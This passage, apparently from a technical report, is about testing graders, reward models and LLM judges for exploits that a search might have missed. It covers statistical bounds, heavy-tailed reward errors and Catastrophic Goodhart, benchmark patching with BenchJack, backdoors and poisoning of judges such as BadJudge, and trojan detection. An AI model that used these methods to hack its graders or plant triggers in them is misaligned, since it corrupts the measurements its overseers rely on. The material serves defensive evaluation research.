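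Another of their backdoors stays undetectable even when someone inspects the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices or graphs are hard to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by adding bad examples to the training data lack this kind of protection.

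An LLM judge that passes or fails answers is also a classifier, so the signature method should in principle work on it too. An exam board or AI developer could then buy a grader and test it for years without discovering that every failing answer has a slightly altered version that passes, which would let the supplier sell passing grades.

The buyer has to get its assurance from how the grader was trained. It can train the grader itself, or require a proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the buyer provided. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The buyer can also average the grader's output over many slightly randomised copies of each input, so that a change much smaller than the added noise has little effect. But a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design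 a backdoor that uses larger changes, and more noise makes the grader worse on honest inputs.

None of this suggests that ordinary training produces such well-hidden flaws; somebody has to plant them. If no feasible search can find a flaw, a model trained against the grader won't find it either, so the flaw endangers only people who have to worry about the owner of the key. A developer worried only about its own training runs needs to know the largest over-score that a realistic search could reach, which may be far below W.

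### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that each try has the same chance p of producing an exploit, independently of the others. Then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 300 tries find nothing, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

or about 1% per try. A quick approximation is 3/n. The last column shows how likely a test of each size is to miss an exploit that turns up once in 10,000 tries.

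| Tries, all clean | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

If an exploit appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a search of 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and a search of 300 tries will hardly ever find it. Liu and colleagues graded at least 1.2 million answers in each training run. Even if the model never changed, a run that long would produce the exploit about 120 times, and reinforcement learning would make it more common each time it earned a reward.

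The bound depends on the tester recognising an exploit when one turns up. If the reference check catches only 60% of them, 300 clean tries give a bound of 1.7% instead of 1%.

The tries must also be independent. The 25 rounds of a BITE search aren't independent, because each round edits an answer from an earlier one. A tester can count each complete search as one try, but this leaves far fewer tries. If 20 searches from fresh starting points all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 14%.

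The chance of finding an exploit also depends on how the tester spreads the tries over questions. Suppose that on one question in 100, 1% of answers exploit the grader, and that on the other questions none do. The average rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who tries one answer on each of 10,000 random questions has a 63% chance of finding an exploit, but one who tries 10,000 answers on a single random question has only a 1% chance.

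Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar effect in attacks on chatbots. The chance of breaking through on any one request rises quickly with the number of tries, K, but the average over many requests rises slowly, because on some requests a single try almost never works. If the single-try success rates follow a beta distribution whose shape near zero is set by α, the share of requests on which all K tries fail shrinks roughly as K^−α. With an α of 0.3, making 100 times as many tries would reduce that share only by a factor of four.

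The same reasoning applies to the size of exploits. If the largest over-score in 300 independent tries is 4 points, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of answers from the same source have a larger over-score. The best found value, B, is in effect an estimate of a high percentile of over-scores for one way of producing answers. It does not limit how far above 4 points the remaining 1% might go.

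### Kinds of exploit that nobody has seen

A tester who has found some exploits will want to know whether other kinds remain. Code breakers in the Second World War had a similar problem because they needed to estimate the probabilities of items missing from their samples. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 that came from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

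The Good–Turing estimate needs only two counts. If a tester collects n exploiting answers and sorts them by the trick they use, and s tricks appear exactly once, then

chance that the next exploiting answer uses a new trick ≈ s/n

If 6 tricks appear only once among 200 exploiting answers, the estimated chance that the next exploiting answer uses a new trick is 6/200, or 3%. This works because we can pick one of the 200 answers at random and treat it as the last to arrive. Its trick would have been new only if none of the other 199 answers used it, which is true of 6 of the 200 answers.

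Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend this estimate for deciding when to release software. s/n is an upper bound only on average, although they call it conservative. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, s/n was at least as large as the true value in 53% of samples. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that the bound holds needs to add a margin to s/n.

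They also stress that the estimate is only as relevant as the source of the reports. A developer can use reports from ordinary users to estimate what the next user will meet, but reports from a program that generates random inputs only give information about that program. In grader testing, for example, BABEL's 100,000 nonsense essays all use the same trick, so s is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new trick. That estimate is correct for the next BABEL essay but useless for any other attack. Deleting duplicates causes the opposite error, because every trick on the list then appears once and s/n is 100%.

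Hardening a grader also changes the answers that people and models submit. If half of the exploiting answers used padding and the developer stops padding from working, those who relied on it will do something else, and the old counts can't be used to predict what.

Two related methods go further. The Chao1 estimator guesses the total number of kinds from those seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

total ≈ kinds seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

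With 20 tricks seen, 6 of them once and 3 of them twice, the estimated total is about 26. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed form of Good–Turing to predict how many new items a language model would produce with 100 times as many queries. It counts items the model knows, but the calculation would be the same for exploits. Language model samples are difficult to use this way, however. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing and Chao1 to such samples, notes that they arrive in groups, and that shuffling them smooths the curves without making the draws independent.

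Capture–recapture is an older method, which ecologists use to count animals and software engineers use to estimate the bugs that inspectors have missed. Suppose that one team finds 20 exploits in a grader, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's exploits. If it found half of all exploits, there must be 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The teams have seen 25 of them, so 5 remain. The estimate is rough, because an overlap of 7 would have given a total of 43 and an overlap of 13 would have given a total of 23.

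The estimate is also likely to be too low, because testers tend to have the same habits. Suppose the grader has 100 exploits, but neither team would think of 70 of them. If the teams search independently for the other 30, they can be expected to share 10, and the estimate is again 30. The method counts only the exploits that both teams could have found. If the teams agree in advance to look in different places, they share fewer exploits and the estimate becomes too high.

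Even a perfect count of exploits would not give the value of W, because exploits differ in severity. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Similarly, the five missing exploits might gain half a point each, or one of them might earn full marks for a blank page. None of the grader studies in the earlier sections used Good–Turing or capture–recapture, although several collected enough exploiting answers to try.

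### How the largest error grows with the budget

To estimate severity, a tester has to extrapolate from the largest errors found so far to those a bigger search would find. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. The table gives the expected largest error among n independent draws for three standard distributions.

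| Draws (n) | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto, exponent 2 (minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the expected maximum by about half if errors are normal and tenfold if they are Pareto. A tester who assumes errors are normal when they are Pareto will badly underestimate what a larger search can find.

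It is hard to tell from the data which case applies, because 100 draws contain only a handful of extreme values. Some tails leave no trace at all in a small sample. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study how the true quality of the selected answer changes as best-of-n draws more answers. They prove that if two graders behave identically except on the top fraction δ of answers, the average quality of the answers they select can differ by at most

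(range of quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

If one answer in 100,000 is gibberish that the grader ranks above everything else, the gibberish can lower the expected quality of the top-ranked answer by at most 1% of the quality range when n = 1,000 answers are sampled, and by up to 63% when n = 100,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of answers can guarantee anything about a sampling budget larger than the set.

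One of their simulations shows this with grader errors drawn from a Student t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. In theory, best-of-n selection with such errors must eventually do no better than picking an answer at random. In the simulation, quality was still rising at 512 draws, the most they tried. They also tested 65 combinations of real reward models and tasks and found few failures, all of them in writing code. But they used 32 answers per question in those tests, which by their own theorem doesn't show what would happen with 1,000.

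Graders with a fixed scale are an exception to the worrying results in the right-hand column. Their errors can't exceed the length of the scale, so the largest error soon stops growing. After that, a larger search can find more errors of that size but not bigger ones.

### Heavy tails and Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what the tail means for a model trained with the usual KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

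e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

There is a proof that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed and the quality isn't, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and writing answers no better than before.

Under the Pareto distribution from the table, one in a million of the original model's answers has an error above 1,000. Suppose a new model gives such an answer once in 1,000 and otherwise behaves the same. Its average reward rises by about 2, but its KL divergence from the original is only 0.006 nats, because 999 in 1,000 answers are unchanged. If the threshold is a million instead, and the new model passes it once in a million answers, the reward still rises by about 2 and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00001 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence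 of at least 2 nats.

This proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that an ordinary run is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL. Best-of-n is safer in this respect, since it can select an extreme answer only if it draws enough answers to find one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a class of moderately heavy tails, the reward from best-of-n grows only as a power of log n. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-n can keep improving even under a heavy-tailed reward if the highest scores go mostly to correct answers.

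Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the best model's answers better without limit if the error and the quality are both light-tailed, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. It would fail, for example, if a grader saw equal numbers of good answers, with quality 1 and normal errors of standard deviation 1, and bad answers, with quality 0 and normal errors of standard deviation 2.

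| Score above | Share of good answers | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.00003% | 0.13% |

A mild search, which keeps answers that score above 1, favours good ones. A hard search, which keeps only answers that score above 6, gets about 4,700 bad answers for every good one, although none of the distributions in the example has a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, as the cutoff rises, the answers above it eventually all come from whichever quality level the grader scores most erratically. This seems a realistic worry for reward models, which learn mostly from competent answers and may be least reliable on strange ones. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured to a link between error and quality.

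Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. But 30,000 samples give almost no information about anything rarer than one in 10,000.

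To reach further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-based search for text that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring text it found was so improbable that a model using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and would raise its average reward by less than 0.03. That gain is too small to justify the divergence for a model in training, so the search found no sign of Catastrophic Goodhart. It ran for 1,000 steps in a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and they say a stronger search might find something worse.

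### Forecasts from small tests

Extrapolation has worked moderately well on a related problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model that behaves well on 1,000 test queries will misbehave when it gets 100,000. They measured the probability p that each query would produce the bad behaviour, which can be informative even when it is tiny, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the behaviour occurred.

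Their method assumes that the largest of these probabilities follow a pattern common to the extremes of many distributions. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that p is one in a million for the query at the top 1% of a test set, and one in 10,000 for the query at the top 0.1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values.

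They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For the dangerous requests, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

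Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a fixed budget would be better spent on a cheap attacking model or an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, they were correct 79% of the time.

Their experiments measured how models behave, not how graders score, and none of the grader studies in the earlier sections used the method. The method would be easy to adapt to an LLM judge. A tester could take 1,000 answers known to be wrong, record the probability that the judge passes each one, and use the ten highest to forecast the highest probability among 100,000 such answers. With many judges, the tester can read these probabilities directly. For the others, the tester would have to sample many verdicts per answer, and estimating a probability of one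 in a million that way takes millions of samples.

Importance sampling can take less compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the researchers steer a model to produce the rare behaviour often, then give each output less weight according to how much more likely the steering made it.

A forecast of this kind holds only for more answers from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, as attackers of graders usually do. Before Zheng and colleagues devised their template, their constant answers almost never won on AlpacaEval. A forecast based on those answers would have applied to 100,000 more like them but could not have predicted the template's success.

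## Tests of whether a search missed worse exploits

When forecasts fail, an experiment can sometimes show that a search missed a worse exploit. Testers can fix the exploits they found and search again, have a stronger attacker test the grader, or plant a flaw and see whether the search finds it.

### Patching a benchmark and attacking it again

Wang and colleagues made BenchJack, their automated auditor of benchmark software, one half of a loop:

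1. BenchJack builds an exploit.
2. A second coding agent studies the exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws, then patches the benchmark.
3. BenchJack audits the patched benchmark and tries to build a new exploit.
4. The loop repeats until BenchJack fails or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

After one round of patching, almost none of the original exploits worked. But another BenchJack search showed that only four of the patches had cut the hack rate by more than half. Hack rates were still high on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A developer who checked the patches only by rerunning the old exploits would have reported hack rates near zero for both.

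The original search could barely improve its score by finding these other exploits, because the exploit it already had passed nearly every task. A search that reaches the top score doesn't show how many other exploits would also reach it. Blocking the known exploit and searching again is a way to find out.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to their design. The benchmarks that stayed secure isolated the agent from the evaluator, scored deterministically and read the agent's output in a strict format. If the agent and the evaluator share a process, a patch to the code can't separate them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular, because they seem to have identified the better-designed benchmarks by how well the first patch worked. One of these four benchmarks is SWE-bench Pro, although they list a shared environment among its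 main flaws.

Wang and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds on these four benchmarks. The hack rate fell below 10% on all of them and reached zero on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing tasks. They call these two fully patched and unhackable, but the experiment can't establish that. It shows only that B, the best value found, is zero for one tool, and W may be higher.

A whole search counts as only one independent test of the patches, even though WebArena has 812 tasks and OSWorld has 369, because one new exploit could pass every task at once. It would take 59 failed BenchJack searches in a row to show with 95% confidence that the next has at most a 5% chance of success.

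Claude Code both attacked the benchmarks and patched them. If it tends to overlook some kind of attack, that kind will be missing from both the exploits and the patches. An independent attacker would have different blind spots. BenchJack can also run on OpenAI's Codex, so the easiest check would be to have Codex attack the patched versions of WebArena and OSWorld. Having a team of human security specialists attack them would be a better check. If either found an exploit, the zero reported for the patched versions would be wrong. Two attackers working separately on an unpatched benchmark would also produce the overlapping lists needed for capture–recapture.

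The hack rate also doesn't show whether a patch is too strict, because a scoring script that failed every submission would have a hack rate of zero. A developer should therefore also run known correct solutions through the patched script, particularly since OpenAI found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected working code.

### Stronger attacks on published defences

Outsiders have long re-tested image classifiers that their developers had declared robust. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labels wrongly because of changes so small that people hardly notice them. Researchers measure a defence by the classifier's accuracy on images that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit.

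In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. The developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that these defences resisted attackers who could see the network's weights. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The classifier still misclassified some slightly altered images, but the gradients that attackers normally use to find such images were missing, random or useless.

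One defence turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. This encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The attackers ran the defence unchanged to get the classifier's output, but calculated the gradient as if the defence were a smooth function. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. The table shows four of the results.

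| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' own tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coded brightness, plus training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Filtering or rebuilding the image first | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

Training on attacked images without the coded brightness kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the coded brightness had weakened the classifier. The random resizing method's developers had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The new attacks got past six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The claims for the remaining two defences, which both rely on training with attacked images, held up.

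Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because it searches badly:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Even unlimited changes don't bring the success rate to 100%.

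One of these signs appeared in the experiments on LLM judges, where JudgeDeceiver, which uses the judge's weights, found nothing against a small DeepSeek model that BITE exploited using only the judge's scores. The absence of all five signs is much weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

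Developers responded to such failures by attacking their own defences more seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that had faced an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 of the recent defences they tested. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

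The developers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. Others set the search to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Testers of graders make the second mistake when they maximise the score instead of the over-score, as the Adv-RM experiments showed.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences for variety, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they didn't drop any defence after seeing how it did, and the failure of all 13 is strong evidence that an adaptive attack by a system's own developers is a weak test.

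They also concluded that people can't automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. BenchJack's second searches suggest this is no longer quite right. A coding agent can read a patch and devise a way round it, which the fixed search algorithms of 2020 could not do. Scoring scripts are probably an easy case, though, since the agent can read the whole defence as code. It can't read a hardened reward model that way, because the model consists of numerical weights.

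Graders have had much less of this outside scrutiny. Al Masoud and colleagues, who screened 863 works and kept 45, found that surveys of the security of LLM judges were largely missing. Among the experiments on judges, AdvJudge-Zero comes closest to a re-attack. Its search beat a fixed list of ten answers, but on judges that nobody had hardened. The hardened graders (the judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained, Adv-RM's reward models and the BABEL detector) faced only tests that their own developers chose, at least in the papers that introduced them, as the image classifiers had before outsiders attacked them.

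### A classifier that took twice as long to fool

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a text classifier to resist human attackers and measured how much harder it became for them to fool it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which used a language model that adds a sentence to a story. The classifier estimates the probability that the new sentence describes an injury to a character, and a filter discards the sentence if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The classifier fails when it rates a sentence that describes an injury as safe, which is equivalent to an over-score by a grader.

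The researchers collected failures in three rounds and retrained the classifier on them. Contractors wrote the first batch by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased that batch. For the last batch, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury estimate. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

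| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Random testing would not have revealed this improvement, because every version of the classifier failed to flag two or three of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 ordinary examples.

The time to find a failure depends on the failures that people find most easily, and most of those the contractors found were borderline. In a sample of ten that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. The worst in the equivalent sample for the original classifier was about a character who had lost his only hand. One researcher, who rated such samples without knowing which classifier each had fooled, found that they became somewhat milder as the training went on. This trend does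 not show that the worst failures had gone, because the contractors were told to push the injury estimate as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. People with that goal will drift towards borderline cases whether or not worse ones remain.

The search did miss worse exploits. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the same tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. Writing the sentence took about 40 minutes, only one and a half times the contractors' average for a borderline case, though one attempt by an expert is weak evidence of the typical time.

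Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as well. Most of the new failures therefore came from weaknesses that had been there from the start and that the earlier rounds had missed, not from the retraining.

The researchers later said that their first announcement of the project had been too positive. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attack examples rather than injuries. They had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat a few simple tactics. Retraining after every small batch would have forced contractors to find new tactics, and rewarding severity would have directed them to the worst failures.

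The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small even for 2022, and a current language model would be very unlikely to overlook exploding eyes. But the problem with the measurement doesn't depend on model size. Doubling the time it takes to find a typical exploit makes the steepest exploits less steep and can leave W unchanged.

### Planting flaws to test the search

If a stronger attacker finds nothing, either the grader has no worse exploit or the attacker wasn't strong enough. A tester can tell which by planting flaws in the grader, because then there is certainly something to find. A search's recall is the share of planted flaws it finds.

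The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested searches in this way. A trojan is a backdoor that a hidden trigger activates. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers trained a language model to produce 100 target texts, each in response to any of ten trigger texts, for 1,000 triggers in all. Entrants were given the model's weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of the targets as examples. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

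Recall here gives partial credit. If Y is the set of true triggers for a target and X is the set that an entrant proposes, then

recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over each true trigger y, the maximum is over the proposals x, and BLEU measures from 0 to 1 how many short sequences of words two texts share. A separate measure recorded how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a proposed trigger.

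Entrants did far better on the second measure than on recall. They could often make the model produce the target text, but usually with a trigger that the organisers had not planted. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, the best recall was about 0.17, only slightly above the 0.14 that random sentences score because of accidental overlaps. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and perfect recovery is 1, the best result was about 0.03.

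A search with very low recall could still measure severity correctly, because an unplanned trigger that produces the same output does just as much harm as a planted one. But it would be a poor basis for repairs. A developer who removed every trigger that the entrants found would have left nearly all of the planted ones in place, much as patching BenchJack's first exploits left other routes open.

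Maloyan and colleagues also mention that a search for one target's trigger finished much faster when it started from a known trigger for another target. If exploits of graders cluster in the same way, a tester who has found one should start some later searches from it.

Researchers have planted flaws in LLM judges too, though mainly to show how much damage such flaws can do. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who tampers with a judge's training data and also enters a model in a contest scored by that judge. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word or a writing style, to some of the training answers and labels them with the top mark. The attacker's own model then learns to put the trigger in everything it writes.

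An attacker with full control over the judge's training data could use a trigger to raise the model's average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. If 1.5 was the right mark, the judge overscored the model by 3.4 points out of a possible 3.5. Tampering with 1% of the training data was enough to triple the score. An attacker who could only publish good answers containing the trigger, and hope that the judge's developers collected them, still raised the score by 20%. The attack aims to leave the judge's other scores unchanged, so comparing its scores with human marks on ordinary answers would probably not reveal the attack.

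Tong and colleagues say that identifying the trigger is difficult in a judge that generates text, because it has so many possible outputs. Their remedy, which doesn't require finding the trigger, is to average the weights of two judges, one trained to give marks and the other to compare answers. This cut the attack's success to nearly zero. It is useful for a developer who suspects tampering, but it doesn't measure how well a search would have done. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme that ran repeated rounds of trojan detection, covers both methods that analyse a model's weights and methods that reconstruct the trigger.

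### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Recall on planted flaws indicates recall on natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Planted flaws can be much harder. Suppose a trigger consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the score doesn't change until all five are in place. There are about 3 × 10²³ combinations, with no intermediate scores to guide the search. If each correct token raised the score a little, the search could find them one at a time in at most 250,000 tries. Many natural exploits can be found gradually like this. For example, some padding raises the score, and more padding may raise it further. The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe are the extreme case of a planted flaw with no intermediate scores to follow.

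Planted flaws can also be too easy to find. A team that both plants the flaws and designs the search will tend to plant flaws it knows how to look for. Training a model to respond strongly to one narrow pattern may leave traces in the weights that a natural weakness wouldn't.

The estimate of how many exploits a search missed depends heavily on whether natural exploits are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws in a copy of a judge, and a search finds 12 of them along with 9 natural exploits. Recall on the planted flaws is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If the search is equally likely to find a natural exploit, the judge has about 9/0.6 = 15 of them, and the search missed 6. If it is half as likely to find one, the judge has about 9/0.3 = 30, and the search missed 21.

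A tester can reduce this problem by using real flaws from an earlier version of the grader instead of invented ones. Developers who harden a grader usually still have the earlier version, with exploits whose size they know. They can give that version to a new team without saying what was wrong with it. If the team misses a 5-point exploit that the developers have already repaired, its failure to find one that large in the current version is very weak evidence that none exists. The old exploits are still a biased sample, because somebody found them once, so a search that finds them all may still miss harder ones.

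Planting flaws of several sizes would also let testers measure how recall varies with severity. A search might find nine in ten of the flaws worth 5 points but only one in ten of those worth half a point. Its overall recall would look mediocre even though it rarely missed a serious flaw.

### What a report on robustness should state

Nobody else can check the claim "This judge resisted our attacks." Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, such as a stated accuracy under changes of a stated size, against an attacker with full access. A similar claim about a grader needs a few more details. The table gives examples of these for an invented LLM judge that marks from 1 to 10.

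| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed answers | Any text of up to 1,000 words, on or off the topic |
| Access | Scores and verdict probabilities, the judge's instructions and a description of its defences, but no weights |
| Search budget | 50 separate searches of 2,000 queries each |
| Attackers | Two outside teams, neither of which helped to harden the judge |
| Reference quality | Average mark from three specialists who didn't see the judge's score |
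| Largest over-score found | 5 points |
| Gain from the last round | The last ten searches raised it from 4 points to 5 |

Athalye and colleagues think that attackers should at least know a system's design and training method and be able to query it. They also argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to a few thousand steps. This is right for a public benchmark, which anyone may attack for as long as they like. If a developer will use a reward model for one training run, the natural limit is the number of answers it will grade in that run, and the test should come as close to that number as possible.

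Any change to the grader makes earlier attacks out of date, so developers need to run a new adaptive attack against the final version. Athalye and colleagues compare this to evaluating a model on test data not used in its training. For scoring scripts, the checklist by Wang and colleagues includes a very easy test, which is to submit an empty response to every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw. They also warn against leaving crashed tasks out of the total.

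A tester who runs several attacks should combine them answer by answer. Reporting only the most successful attack makes the grader look safer than it is, because for attacks a and answers i,

max over a of [average over i of over-score(a, i)] ≤ average over i of [max over a of over-score(a, i)]

If one attack works on half of the answers and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds every time.

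The gain from the last round is the easiest of these figures to misread. Ten more searches that add nothing may only have repeated what earlier ones did, and gains can resume after a pause, as JudgeDeceiver's did. There is a simple benchmark for independent searches of the same kind. If no two searches reach exactly the same over-score, each is equally likely to hold the record, so after n searches, the chance that m more will beat the record is

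m / (n + m)

After 50 searches, another ten have a 17% chance of finding a worse exploit, and another 50 have a 50% chance. These chances don't depend on how quickly large errors become rare, but they are lower when errors are scored on a short scale and several searches can tie for the worst. The formula doesn't estimate how much worse the new exploit would be, and it stops applying when someone uses a new kind of attack. The last round is therefore more informative if it includes an attacker who took no part in the earlier ones.
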